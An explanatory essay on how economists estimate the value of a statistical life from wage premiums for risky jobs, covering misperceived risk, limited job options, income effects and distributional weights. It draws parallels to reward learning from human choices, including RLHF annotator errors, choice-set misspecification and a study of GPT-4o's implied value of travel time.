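An observer can infer rewards more reliably from a person who follows the logit choice model and whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth. This person keeps taking worse actions some of the time, but less often the worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer can recover the differences in reward by counting how often the person takes each action. If the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error falls to roughly a tenth of its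 earlier size with 100 times as many choices.

Suppose a worker thinks a risky job is $200 better than a safe one when it is really $200 worse, and the noise scale is $200. The worker takes the risky job 73 percent of the time at first and 27 percent of the time after learning the truth. If the worker learns the truth after the first 100 of 1,000 choices, an observer who pools all the choices will infer that the risky job is $155 worse. After 10,000 choices, the estimate will be $195, close to the true figure.

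The observer also needs to know the noise scale, and the person has to keep choosing every option. If the person picks any one option only rarely, the guarantee becomes much weaker. For choices in more than one situation, the method recovers action values, not the reward itself.

The guarantee requires that people eventually learn the truth, which is its hardest requirement to meet in dangerous jobs. It doesn't apply to someone whose b stays at 0.5 for a whole career. The proofs also assume that a given action always earns the same reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether the results hold when rewards are random. A dangerous job is an extreme case of random reward if it is uneventful on most days and fatal on very few.

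### Asking people what they believe

Economists mainly correct for misperceived risk by asking workers how dangerous they think their jobs are. If workers report their beliefs accurately, regressing wages on their answers instead of on official death rates estimates V directly. Alternatively, economists can use the answers to estimate b and divide the usual VSL by it. If the usual VSL is $10 million and b is 0.5, the corrected figure is $20 million. If b could be between 0.4 and 0.6, the corrected figure could be between about $17 million and $25 million.

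The correction fails as b approaches zero. Workers who can't tell safe jobs from dangerous ones don't ask for extra pay to take the dangerous ones, so their wages contain almost no information about how much they value safety. If Singleton is right about workers without a high school diploma, no multiplier can recover their VSL from their wages.

Small details of a survey's design can also change the result. Viscusi describes a study by Gegax, Gerking and Schulze that asked workers to choose their yearly risk of death from a list running from 1 in 4,000 to 10 in 4,000. The list did not include the national average at the time, which was about 1 in 10,000. White-collar workers put their own risk at 1 in 2,000, five times that average. Viscusi argues that the scale inflated the answers and so lowered the estimated VSL. This is plausible, but the effect depends on how the scale inflated them.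 Adding the same amount to every answer would not change the estimate. If the scale made the differences in risk between jobs look 2.5 times as large as workers believed them to be, the estimated VSL would fall from $10 million to $4 million.

In several studies, premiums based on workers' own beliefs did not differ significantly from those based on official rates. This is some evidence against very large misperceptions, though imprecise estimates can fail to differ significantly even when the true values are far apart. Measuring beliefs is still worthwhile, and economists would learn more by asking about fatal risk across jobs with very different death rates, on a scale that includes the safest jobs.

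This correction is easier to make in reward learning than in economics when people give demonstrations in a simulator. Researchers can run a simulated road thousands of times to find its true crash rate, ask drivers to estimate the rate on several roads, and pay them for accuracy. They can then work out b for each driver. Alternatively, they can show drivers the results until their estimates are accurate and then collect the demonstrations, whereas economists can't have workers learn the risk of fatal accidents through practice.

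Misperception also matters for annotators, the people who compare answers in RLHF. Suppose answer A has a 90 percent chance of being correct and answer B a 50 percent chance, but annotators with b at 0.5 put the chances at 80 and 60 percent. If the answers are otherwise alike and annotators prefer A 73 percent of the time, the difference in reward is 1, which reflects the weight they gave to a perceived 20-point difference in accuracy. A reward function based on the real 40-point difference will give accuracy only half the weight that annotators do. Tone and length are easy to see, so they keep their full weight, and a model trained on this reward will sacrifice too much accuracy for style.

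Developers could ask annotators how likely each answer is to be correct, check a sample of the answers, and use the results to estimate b and correct the weight on accuracy. They could also show annotators a fact-check before they choose, much as Viscusi and O'Connor gave workers warning labels. Both methods would make each comparison slower and more expensive, so they suit subjects like medicine best, where annotators are likely to be wrong and mistakes are harmful.

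Annotators also have many more relevant beliefs than workers in a wage study, whose main relevant belief is about the risk of death. An annotator comparing two answers about back pain may have views on how well each treatment works, what side effects it has, and whether the reader will follow the advice. A developer can correct only the beliefs they think to ask about.

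## Constrained choice

Even workers who know the risks exactly can choose only among the jobs they can get. Suppose a worker takes a job at $41,000 a year with an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and turns down a safe one at $40,000. The worker's VSL is then at most $10 million. Now suppose no safe job was available, and the alternative was to live on $15,000 without working. The risky job pays $26,000 more, so accepting it shows only that the worker's VSL is at most $260 million. Counting the value of the worker's lost free time would lower this bound, but probably not by enough to make it useful.

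Payroll data look the same in both cases. An analyst who sees that similar safe jobs pay $40,000 will report $10 million either way, even if the second worker would have wanted $3,000 to leave a safe job for this one.

### Costly job search

The standard theory of wage premiums lets workers move to whichever job suits them best. Real workers have to search, and often accept an offer without knowing what else they might have found. Hwang, Mortensen and Reed showed in 1998 that the need to search can hide a wage premium or reverse it. Productive employers can afford both higher pay and safer work, while less productive ones offer less of both and hire people who haven't found anything better.

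Here is an invented market with two employers. All the workers have the same skills and want $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk, and both employers pay exactly that:

| Employer | Safe jobs | Risky jobs |
|---|---|---|
| High-paying | 90 at $43,000 | 10 at $44,000 |
| Low-paying | 10 at $40,000 | 90 at $41,000 |

Across both employers, safe jobs pay $42,700 on average and risky jobs pay $41,300. A regression that ignores the employer would give a VSL of minus $14 million. If the high-paying employer had the 90 risky jobs and the low-paying employer had the 90 safe jobs, the same regression would give $34 million. The workers' own rate is $10 million in both cases.

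The same problem arises with other features of jobs. In *The Pervasive Absence of Compensating Differentials* (2009), Bonhomme and Jolivet found that European workers cared a lot about features such as job security, but jobs without them paid little extra. They attributed this to the difficulty of moving between jobs.

### Employers' power over pay

An employer can hold wages down when leaving is costly for its workers. Ann Rosenthal, a former US Labor Department lawyer, describes one such cost in *Unequal workplace power deprives workers of the ability to protect themselves*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. Workers who quit to avoid a danger such as COVID-19 lose both their pay and their eligibility for unemployment insurance.

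Low pay doesn't by itself remove the premium for risk. If a town's only employer can fill its safe jobs at $20,000, it still has to offer $21,000 for the risky ones, as long as workers can choose between the two. The gap still implies a VSL of $10 million. (Poverty may reduce the $1,000, but that is an effect of income.) The premium disappears if the employer assigns people to jobs as it likes, or if the only vacancies are dangerous. The premium therefore depends on whether workers can choose between safe and risky work, and a low wage is only a rough sign that they can't.

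Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, argue that wage gaps understate what workers want because employers hire fewer people when wages rise. In their analysis, the gap equals the premium workers require only if labour demand is perfectly inelastic, meaning employers would hire the same number of people at any wage. Suppose safe and risky jobs both pay $40,000 until workers discover the extra risk, for which they want $1,000. Some of them leave, and employers respond partly by raising pay and partly by cutting jobs. The risky wage settles at $40,600, and the $600 gap implies a VSL of $6 million.

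This result depends on workers being unable to move to safe jobs. Anyone who stays at $40,600 is $400 worse off than in a safe job, so if safe jobs are available, people will keep leaving until the pay gap reaches $1,000. Labour demand then determines how many risky jobs remain, but not how much extra they pay. The argument is more convincing where safe vacancies are scarce, or where the people who stay like the risky job for other reasons.

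### Whether dangerous jobs pay more

Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, questioned whether the premium exists. Some industries pay nearly everyone well, perhaps because they share their profits with staff. If those industries are also dangerous, a wage regression will wrongly attribute the high pay to the danger, as in the case that gave $34 million. Using American survey data from 1982, Dorman and Hagstrom found that the estimated premiums changed dramatically when they added industry variables, such as value added per worker. Their strongest finding was that non-union workers in riskier jobs probably earned less than similar workers in safer ones. Union members did receive a premium, but a smaller one than Viscusi and his co-authors had found in the same data.

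Dorman and Les Boden extended the critique in EPI's *Risk without reward* (2021). They cite a proof by Lang and Majumdar that when job search is costly, full compensation for risk is a special case, and riskier jobs can even pay less. They also find it suspicious that danger is the only unpleasant feature of work for which economists regularly report a premium. Finally, they cite Viscusi's 2003 estimate that the percentage premium for fatal risk was just under 60 percent as large for Black workers as for white workers. Few people would conclude that Black workers care less about dying, and Dorman and Boden ask why the premium should measure what white workers want if it doesn't measure what Black workers want.

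Viscusi has replied that many studies included industry variables and still found a premium. He also argues that these variables can obscure a real premium. When every worker in an industry has the same official death rate, a premium for danger is hard to separate from a premium for working in that industry. In part of Dorman and Hagstrom's results, the union premium remained after they added industry variables, and the fall in the non-union premium was too small to distinguish from chance.

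That reply weakens the claim that non-union workers get nothing, but it doesn't show that they are fully compensated. If the data can't separate two explanations, they don't support either. The newer death rates for each combination of industry and occupation help more because economists can use them to compare labourers with clerks in the same industry.

Kniesner and Viscusi accept that workers do not all have the same jobs to choose from. They describe segmented labour markets, in which some groups, including Black workers and Mexican immigrants, face larger risks and receive less pay for them. A worker in such a market may have no good way to show that they place a high value on safety. Suppose the safest job open to someone carries a 3 in 10,000 risk of death, and riskier jobs pay $600 more for each additional 1 in 10,000. A worker who wants $1,000 for each such increase takes the safest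 job. The analyst sees a wage curve with a slope of $600 and reports a VSL of $6 million, but the worker's choice shows only that $600 is not enough for them to accept more risk.

The two sides also agree that unions matter. Kniesner and Viscusi describe a review of ten American studies of fatal risk, eight of which found a higher VSL for union members. Unions may inform their members better about danger, or they may have more power to win them higher pay for it, and we can't tell which from the wage data.

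The dispute continues. In January 2026, The New York Times explained the VSL with an example about lumberjacks' pay. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, saying Dorman had convinced him there was no evidence of wage premiums for dangerous work. Commenters cited newer studies, including one on Alaskan fishing crews. Someone who appears to be Dorman replied that the fishing study doesn't properly separate the risk of bad weather from its unpleasantness, and that a premium there would not be surprising because the danger is vivid and skilled deckhands are probably scarce.

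Kniesner and Viscusi report that Kurt Lavetti, in that study, estimated a VSL of $12.6 million at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The estimate fell to $6.6 million after he controlled for unobserved differences between workers, between employers, and in how well the two were matched. Controls of this kind don't always lower the estimate. Dorman recalls in Gelman's earlier post on *Risk without reward* that every economist who reviewed the EPI report thought the usual bias was downward, because of unmeasured differences in workers' skill. The evidence that some dangerous jobs pay a premium is good, but it is much weaker for non-union workers with few options, and a single VSL for the whole workforce hides the difference.

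### Evidence and consent

Critics of the VSL often claim both that a choice among a few bad options is little evidence of what a person values, and that a forced choice shouldn't count, whatever it reveals. The first claim is empirical and the second is moral. Someone who hands a wallet containing $50 to an armed robber reveals quite clearly that they prefer their life to the wallet, but this doesn't make the robbery fair or mean that a life is worth $50.

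Better data can reduce the empirical problem. If we knew every job a worker could have had, we could calculate the right bound even if all the jobs were terrible, but no amount of data would settle the moral question.

Dorman and Boden's findings don't imply that safety is worth less, either. In their EPI report, they allow that workers may receive some extra pay for dangerous work and still be worse off than if the employer had removed the danger. On that view, a small premium is a reason for more regulation. They are arguing against people who say that safety rules are unnecessary because the market already compensates workers in full. Agencies that use the VSL usually do so to justify safety rules, so an estimate that is too low because workers had no alternatives will lead to too little protection for people like them.

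### Learning from job moves

Economists can learn more about workers' options by following people from job to job. Someone who changes jobs has shown that they could get at least two. Kniesner and Viscusi cite two studies that compared changes in pay with changes in risk, one of which included only people who had changed jobs. Both found VSLs in the usual range.

But people rarely change jobs at random. Suppose workers with a VSL of $10 million receive random offers, half for jobs one step (1 in 10,000) riskier than their own and half for jobs one step safer. The pay change is equally likely to be anything from a $3,000 cut to a $3,000 rise. Workers accept a riskier job only if pay rises by more than $1,000, so those who accept get an average raise of $2,000. They accept a safer job unless pay falls by more than $1,000, so those who accept get an average raise of $1,000. An analyst comparing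 the two groups sees a $1,000 difference in raises for a two-step difference in risk. This implies a premium of $500 per step and a VSL of $5 million, half the true figure.

Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, found that this kind of problem matters in practice. In data linking workers to employers for all jobs in Brazil from 2003 to 2010, the common methods that follow workers over time made the downward bias worse. They address this by also controlling for unobserved differences between workplaces, on the grounds that firms offer many different jobs.

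In the market with two employers, this correction would work perfectly, because comparing safe and risky jobs at the same employer gives a gap of $1,000 whichever employer has more of the dangerous work. But the correction requires that workers can choose between an employer's safe and risky jobs, or at least that the employer sets pay as if they could. If a firm sends its newest recruits to the dangerous jobs and pays everyone the same, a comparison of jobs within the firm will show no premium, however much the recruits dislike the danger.

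Job moves can also reveal how people value a whole employer. The economist Isaac Sorkin, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do compensating differentials play a key role in boosting inequality?* (2015), used American records covering 1.5 million firms and 100 million workers. If people regularly leave a high-paying firm for a lower-paying one, the second firm probably offers something they value besides money. Sorkin concluded that differences in what firms offer besides pay explain at least as much of the inequality in pay between firms as does the extra pay that workers at some firms receive because job search is costly.

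This gives the value of everything about the firm except its pay, and danger may be a small part of that. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree about which firms pay the most but disagree about which they would rather work for, so a single ranking of firms would misrepresent many workers' preferences.

### Options people did not consider

A job may be open to a worker who has never heard of it. Economists call the options that someone actually weighs their consideration set, and the probability of choosing option a is then

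P(a) = Σ P(C) × P(a|C)

P(C) is the probability that the person considers the set of options C, P(a|C) is the probability of choosing a from that set, and the sum runs over all possible sets.

In the earlier logit example, 73 percent of workers took the risky job at a premium of $1,000, and with a noise scale of $200 this implied a VSL of $8 million. Now suppose 46 percent of the workers knew only about the risky job, and the rest knew about both jobs and split evenly between them. The share taking the risky job is still 73 percent (46 plus half of 54), but the even split means that the workers' price for the risk is $1,000 and their VSL is $10 million.

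Observing choices at other wages would help. If the premium fell to zero, a model in which everyone considered both jobs would predict that about 2 percent would take the risky one. In fact about 46 percent would, as long as it was still better than having no job. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl showed in 2021 that economists can sometimes estimate which options people considered without asking them. For example, someone who shops around only when their current insurance plan gets worse will respond to a price rise in that plan but miss an equal price cut in a rival plan. If they always compared both plans, they would respond equally to either change. The method needs many prices that vary independently, which shoppers face more often than workers do.

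Alternatively, economists can report bounds. Someone who leaves a $41,000 job for an otherwise identical one that pays $39,500 and has a risk of death that is lower by 1 in 10,000 has a VSL of at least $15 million. Someone who moves the other way has a VSL of at most $15 million. Surveys that ask about rejected offers can supply more bounds. Ashenfelter and Greenstone presented their VSL from speed limits as an upper bound, since states that chose the higher limit must have valued the time saved more than the lives lost. A bound requires fewer assumptions than a point estimate, but we still have to know what the alternative was and who made the choice, which in this case was states rather than drivers.

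### When a machine assumes the wrong options

Reward learning has the same problem when a machine is wrong about what a person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that people like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

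They tested different errors in simulated grids where an agent walks to a goal, worth 2 points, and loses points for touching lava and for taking too long. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from a limited set, and a robot inferred the reward with the logit choice model, using its own assumption about which paths were possible. The loss is how much worse the robot then did than one that knew the true set, averaged over 24 cases for each kind of error:

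| The robot's error | Could the person take the best path? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked, including the best path | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves out real options and adds others, including the best path | No | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues proved that the errors in the first two rows cancel out, and so are harmless on average, if the person would make the same choice from either set and each error is as likely as its mirror image. Individual robots still did better or worse than they would have with the right set. The second condition is doubtful outside a simulation, because an observer is probably more likely to overlook an obstacle than an opportunity.

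The losses in the last row are severe because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. In one case, both paths open to the person were long and crossed a lot of lava, and the person took the slightly better one. Every other path on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava. The worst loss in this row was 24.7 points, compared with 1.6 in the row above.

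Suppose a worker takes a dangerous job at $30,000 because the alternative is unemployment with an income of $15,000. If a machine's list of the worker's options wrongly includes a safe job at $40,000 and omits unemployment, the machine will infer that the worker likes danger or dislikes money. Adding unemployment to the list would help, because the machine's inference would then reflect the worker's choice of $30,000 over $15,000.

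Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set for this reason. The bad options in the set make this safer because they give the machine something worse to compare the choice with. Adding attractive options that the person never had still does harm, as the fourth row shows. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot lost 0.67 points because of that extra path.

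A machine can also look for signs that its list is wrong. If someone does something that is impossible according to the list, the machine should fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues also propose that the machine ask the person about unlikely combinations of options and choices. Asking "Could you have taken the safe job?" would resolve the worker's case.

### Two poor answers and a ranked feed

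Developers who use RLHF know the choice set exactly, because they give annotators the two answers to compare. But a preference between two answers doesn't show that either is good. Suppose an honest "I don't know" would score 0, and two false answers score −3 and −4. Annotators who see only the false answers would prefer the first 73 percent of the time. If they saw all three, they would choose "I don't know" about 94 percent of the time and the first false answer about 5 percent.

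The reward function correctly records that the first false answer is better by 1. A developer goes wrong by treating the preferred answer as an example of good work and training a model to copy it. Letting annotators mark both answers as unacceptable would prevent this, as would including a cautious answer in some of the comparisons. Either would give the developer a baseline for judging whether an answer is good enough, which pairs of poor answers can't provide.

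Annotators may also fail to consider both answers. If 46 percent of them read only the first answer and choose it, and the rest split evenly, 73 percent will choose the first answer even though the two are equally good. Showing another group the answers in the opposite order would reveal the problem, because 73 percent would then choose the other answer.

In a ranked feed, the system that learns from people's choices also determines which options they see. Suppose 90 percent of users see the top post and 10 percent scroll down to the twentieth, and each post gets a click from 20 percent of those who see it. The top post gets clicks from 18 percent of all users and the twentieth from 2 percent. A system that doesn't adjust for how many users saw each post will rate the top post as nine times as popular as the twentieth and keep it at the top, where it will collect more clicks.

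Dividing each click rate by the share of users who saw the post gives 20 percent for both. A platform can estimate those shares by shuffling the order for a small group of users. But a high position has advantages besides being seen. In a 2005 study of search results, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues found that people tended to click the top result even after the researchers had swapped it with the second, apparently because they trusted the ranking. Shuffling can measure this effect too, but only for posts that the platform shows. A post that is never shown has no viewers and no clicks, so its appeal is unknown.

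## Income effects

Someone who knows the risks and has plenty of jobs to choose from may still accept danger for a small sum because they are poor. The less money people have, the more each dollar matters to them, so a smaller premium makes up for the same risk. Two people who are equally keen to stay alive can therefore have very different VSLs.

### The value of life and the value of a dollar

The VSL is the utility a worker would lose by dying, divided by the expected marginal utility of money, or what one more dollar is worth to them. We can infer only this ratio from wages, so a high VSL may mean that someone values survival highly or that they can easily spare the money.

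Economists often assume that utility rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling someone's income halves the value of one more dollar. Suppose two people earn $30,000 and $120,000, and survival is worth 100 units of utility to each. An extra dollar is worth 1/30,000 of a unit to the lower earner and 1/120,000 to the higher earner. If the risk is small and money is worth nothing after death, the lower earner's VSL is $3 million and the higher earner's is $12 million.

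A higher income also makes life itself a little better. Under log utility, quadrupling income adds about 1.4 units to the value of survival, which would raise the higher earner's VSL to about $12.2 million. Nearly all of the difference between the two people's VSLs still comes from how much a dollar is worth to each of them.

One person's VSL can change in the same way. Suppose the worker who accepts $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk earns $50,000. If the worker's income doubled, they would want about $2,000 for the same risk, although their desire to live would be barely stronger.

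The percentage rise in the VSL for each 1 percent rise in income is called its income elasticity. If everyone has the same utility function and money is worth nothing after death, then at small risks

income elasticity = γ + w/VSL

where w is income and γ is the percentage fall in the value of a dollar for each 1 percent rise in income. Log utility makes γ equal to 1. For a worker with an income of $50,000 and a VSL of $10 million, the second term is only 0.005. On these assumptions, an estimate of the income elasticity is also an estimate of how quickly money loses its value as people get richer.

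### How fast the VSL rises with income

*The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviewed more than 60 studies of fatal risk from ten countries and put the income elasticity of the VSL at about 0.5 to 0.6. Many later estimates are higher. Kniesner and Viscusi describe a 2017 analysis that allowed for selective publication and found 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States and 1.0 for other countries. An analysis of workers at different wages in a single American survey found an average of 1.44, with estimates falling from 2.2 among low earners to 1.2 among high earners. Costa and Kahn studied how the American VSL changed between 1940 and 1980 and found 1.5 to 1.7.

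The largest recent analysis is OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, which pools 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries. Its main estimates of the income elasticity of the VSL are between 1.0 and 1.1. The elasticity seems to be higher in poorer countries, where estimates range from 1.16 to 2.14, but the estimates for rich countries vary too much to be informative, from −0.6 to 1.5. OECD also tried to measure how the VSL changes within a country as it gets richer, but the confidence interval ran from −1.5 to 4.8, so the data don't show whether the VSL rises. Agencies need this within-country elasticity to update their VSLs, and HHS assumes it is 1.

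These differences have a large effect on the VSL. If it is $12 million at an income of $120,000, then at $30,000 it is $6 million with an elasticity of 0.5, $3 million with an elasticity of 1, and $1.5 million with an elasticity of 1.5. An elasticity near 1 seems reasonable for comparing countries. The higher estimates from within the United States are harder to interpret. Low-paid workers may accept little extra pay for risk because they lack alternatives, which would look like an effect of income.

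### Paying for safety and being paid for risk

Willingness to pay is the most that someone would give up for extra safety. Willingness to accept is the least they would take to give that safety up. The two are almost equal for small risks but separate as the risk grows. For the person who earns $30,000 in the log utility example, they are:

| Risk of death | Would pay to remove it | Would accept to take it on |
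|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $299 | $302 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,855 | $3,158 |
| 1 in 100 | $19,000 | $52,400 |
| 1 in 10 | $29,999 | $2 billion |

At the level of risk found in most jobs, income accounts for a gap of about 1 percent between willingness to accept and willingness to pay. The gaps measured in surveys and experiments are much larger. Horowitz and McConnell (2002) reviewed studies of many kinds of goods and found that willingness to accept was, on average, about seven times willingness to pay. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and other goods that people don't buy in markets.

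The usual explanation is that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. The gap could be a serious problem for the VSL because wage studies arguably measure how much pay people accept to take on risk, whereas a safety rule should be valued at what people would pay to reduce risk. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak (2014), in *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates*, point out that with a sevenfold gap, a VSL of $7 million would have to fall to $1 million.

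They model the extra pain of a pay cut as λ times the utility of the lost pay. The worker is then less willing to give up pay for safety, and if p is the yearly risk of death,

willingness to accept / willingness to pay = (1 − p + λ)/(1 − p)

If λ is 1 and the risk is small, the ratio is 2. A worker who demands $1,000 to take on a 1 in 10,000 risk would give up only $500 to eliminate a risk of the same size.

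Kniesner and colleagues tested for a gap by comparing moves to riskier jobs with moves to safer ones, using data on 2,036 American men from 1993 to 2001. In their preferred model, pay changes in the year men switched jobs implied a VSL of $8.3 million for moves to riskier jobs and $6.8 million for moves to safer ones. When they averaged death rates over three years to reduce random variation, the gap reversed, with figures of $7.2 million and $13.1 million. Neither difference was statistically significant.

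That is good evidence against a sevenfold gap, but weaker evidence that the two amounts are equal. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio reached 3.4 with yearly death rates and 1.4 with three-year averages, and some simpler models couldn't rule out a ratio of 5. People take only the offers they like, which should make the pay rises for riskier jobs look too large and the pay cuts for safer jobs look too small. This would exaggerate any gap, which is a point in favour of equality. Workers also have more practice at choosing jobs than most people have at selling a mug in a laboratory, and their risk of death is tiny both before and after the move.

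### One value for everyone

US agencies mostly use the same VSL for rich and poor people. Suppose half the population earns $30,000 and has a VSL of $3 million, while the other half earns $120,000 and has a VSL of $12 million. Suppose also that a rule costs $500 per person and cuts each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If the agency used each group's own VSL, the rule would be worth $300 per person in a poor neighbourhood, where it would fail a cost-benefit test, and $1,200 in a rich one, where it would pass. With the average VSL of $7.5 million, the rule is worth $750 per person and passes in both.

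This seems right if a polluting company or taxpayers in general bear the cost. It is harder to defend if the people the rule protects also pay for it, for example through higher rents. The lower earners would then pay $500 for safety that is worth $300 to them, so a rule meant to treat them equally would leave them $200 worse off by their own valuation.

Agencies do adjust the VSL for income over time. If incomes grow by 1 percent a year for 20 years, the $14.1 million that HHS uses will rise to $17.2 million before inflation. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would reach only $15.6 million. Agencies therefore value the lives of a richer future generation more highly, but not the lives of richer people today. This makes sense if each generation pays for its own safety, but less sense for pollution that outlasts the people who caused it.

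Many countries have few VSL studies of their own, so analysts often transfer a figure from elsewhere:

VSL in country B = VSL in country A × (income in B / income in A)^elasticity

Suppose the VSL is $12 million in a rich country, and incomes in a poor country are a sixteenth as high. The poor country's estimated VSL is $3 million with an income elasticity of 0.5, $750,000 with an elasticity of 1, and $187,500 with an elasticity of 1.5. Some adjustment is sensible when the poor country is spending its own money. If its government used the $12 million figure, it would buy safety that its citizens value less than the schools or clinics they could have had instead. But if the rich country used the $750,000 figure to decide how much of its own pollution to let drift across the border, it would count a foreign death as a sixteenth of a domestic one, and the people at risk would get none of the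 savings.

Distributional weights are a more direct correction. They multiply each person's benefits and costs by an estimate of what a dollar is worth to that person. As McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, explains, the principle is that an extra dollar of benefit or burden matters more to a poor person than to a wealthy one. In 2023 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) let agencies use the following weight in its guidance on regulation, Circular A-4:

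weight = (median income of the group / national median income)^−1.4

With a national median of $75,000, a dollar counts as $3.61 for someone on $30,000 and as 52 cents for someone on $120,000.

Log utility implies an exponent of −1 instead, and weights of 2.5 and 0.625. With these weights, the VSLs of $3 million and $12 million both become $7.5 million, the same as using one VSL for everyone. But weights also apply to costs. When lower earners pay $500 for safety worth $300 to them, the weighted cost is $1,250 and the weighted benefit is $750, so the analysis still shows that they lose. Weighting is therefore better in principle than a single VSL. Using both weights and a single VSL would correct for income twice. The 2023 circular exempted the value of preventing deaths from its weights.

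The weight depends heavily on the exponent. OMB's 1.4 is close to the income elasticity of 1.44 from the American survey. If the true elasticity were 0.5, the formula linking it to γ would imply a weight of about 1.6 for someone on $30,000, less than half the weight under OMB's exponent.

Economists also object that weighting is a wasteful way to help the poor. Under OMB's formula, a programme worth $100 to someone earning $30,000 could pass even if it cost people on the median income $350. Giving the poorer person $200 in cash would leave both sides better off. An obvious reply is that governments often don't give the cash. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, from Equitable Growth, argues that weights are feasible for many agencies and can overcome bias against people with lower incomes. Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance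 for Future Revisions*, considered the weights the most problematic part of the new circular because they would stop benefit-cost analysis from being a test of efficiency. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* reports that most of the nine reviewers OMB asked for comments thought the main changes on distribution were ill-advised.

President Trump has since rescinded the 2023 circular and reinstated the 2003 version, which has no such weights. Agencies that value deaths still use one VSL for people of all incomes. A single VSL is a reasonable default when other people pay for the protection, because the exponent is so uncertain. But agencies should also report what a rule costs the poor.

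### Comparisons without prices

An annotator who compares two answers for RLHF doesn't pay for either, so the value they place on a dollar doesn't affect their choice. A rich annotator and a poor one with equally strong preferences will give the same labels, other things equal. But the reward still needs a unit, and in the logit choice model that unit is the amount of random noise in the individual annotator's choices.

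Suppose two annotators each value a correct answer 2 units of utility more than a wrong one. One is careful and has a noise scale of 1. The other is in a hurry and has a noise scale of 2. The careful annotator picks the correct answer 88 percent of the time and the hurried one 73 percent. If a developer fits a reward function to each person's labels and sets the noise scale to 1, as the Bradley–Terry model does, the fitted rewards for correct and wrong answers will differ by 2 for the careful annotator and by 1 for the hurried one, who will seem to care half as much about accuracy.

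More labels won't fix this, because they determine only the ratio of utility to noise. Carefulness therefore affects these rewards the way wealth affects the VSL. A more careful person's values look larger even if that person doesn't want anything more strongly, which matters when developers pool people's labels.

A developer could rescale the rewards so that the difference between the best and worst answers is the same for everyone. This is similar to using one VSL for all citizens, and has a similar weakness, because some people do have more at stake. Another option is to measure accuracy against something else, such as brevity. If the careful annotator would accept 100 extra words for a given gain in accuracy, so would a hurried annotator with the same values, because the noise cancels out of the ratio. But someone who doesn't mind long answers would accept 500 extra words and would seem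 to care five times as much about accuracy, just as a rich person who pays more for safety can seem to care more about it.

Income matters again when a system learns from purchases or paid use. Suppose users who earn $30,000 would pay $3 a month for one new feature, and an equal number who earn $120,000 would pay $8 a month for another. A system that ranks features by willingness to pay will choose the $8 feature. Under log utility, though, the $3 feature is worth 50 percent more to the users who want it than the $8 feature is to the users who want that one.

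Time spent has a similar problem, often in the opposite direction. Someone whose free time is worth $10 an hour gives up $20 worth of time by watching videos for two hours. Someone whose time is worth $40 an hour gives up the same amount by watching for 30 minutes. A system that counts minutes will treat the first person as four times as interested. Platforms could correct for this if they knew what each user's time was worth, but they would have to infer it or ask for information that many users would rather keep private.

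### Money trade-offs in language models

Language models now book travel and shop for people, so researchers have begun to infer how the models trade money against other things. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They described a driver to it, including the driver's hourly wage, and asked it to rank 13 ways of making a trip that differed in cost, time and whether trucks were on the road. They then fitted a logit model to the rankings and divided the weight on time by the weight on cost.

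The average value of travel time was $7.92 an hour, within the range of $6.02 to $10.56 from a study of human drivers that used the same options. But it barely responded to income:

| Driver's hourly wage | GPT-4o's value of an hour of travel | Share of wage |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $6.74 | 45% |
| $25 | $7.80 | 31% |
| $35 | $8.38 | 24% |
| $50 | $8.77 | 18% |

The income elasticity was between 0.16 and 0.27, depending on the prices offered. Yan and colleagues describe this as well below the human figure. In the human study, travel time was worth 14 to 26 percent of the driver's wage. If that holds at $15 an hour, a driver would pay 35 to 65 cents to save ten minutes, while GPT-4o's rankings imply a price of $1.12. An assistant with these values would choose a $1 toll road to save low-paid drivers ten minutes, even though they would rather avoid the toll.

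The tolls offered affected GPT-4o's implied value of time much more than the driver's wage did. Yan and colleagues repeated the test with higher tolls for the same journey times. For a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is driving on business, their regressions imply a value of time of about $8 an hour with the cheapest set of options and about $43 with the most expensive. People's answers also rise with the prices they are offered, but a fivefold change makes it hard to say that GPT-4o has any particular value of time.

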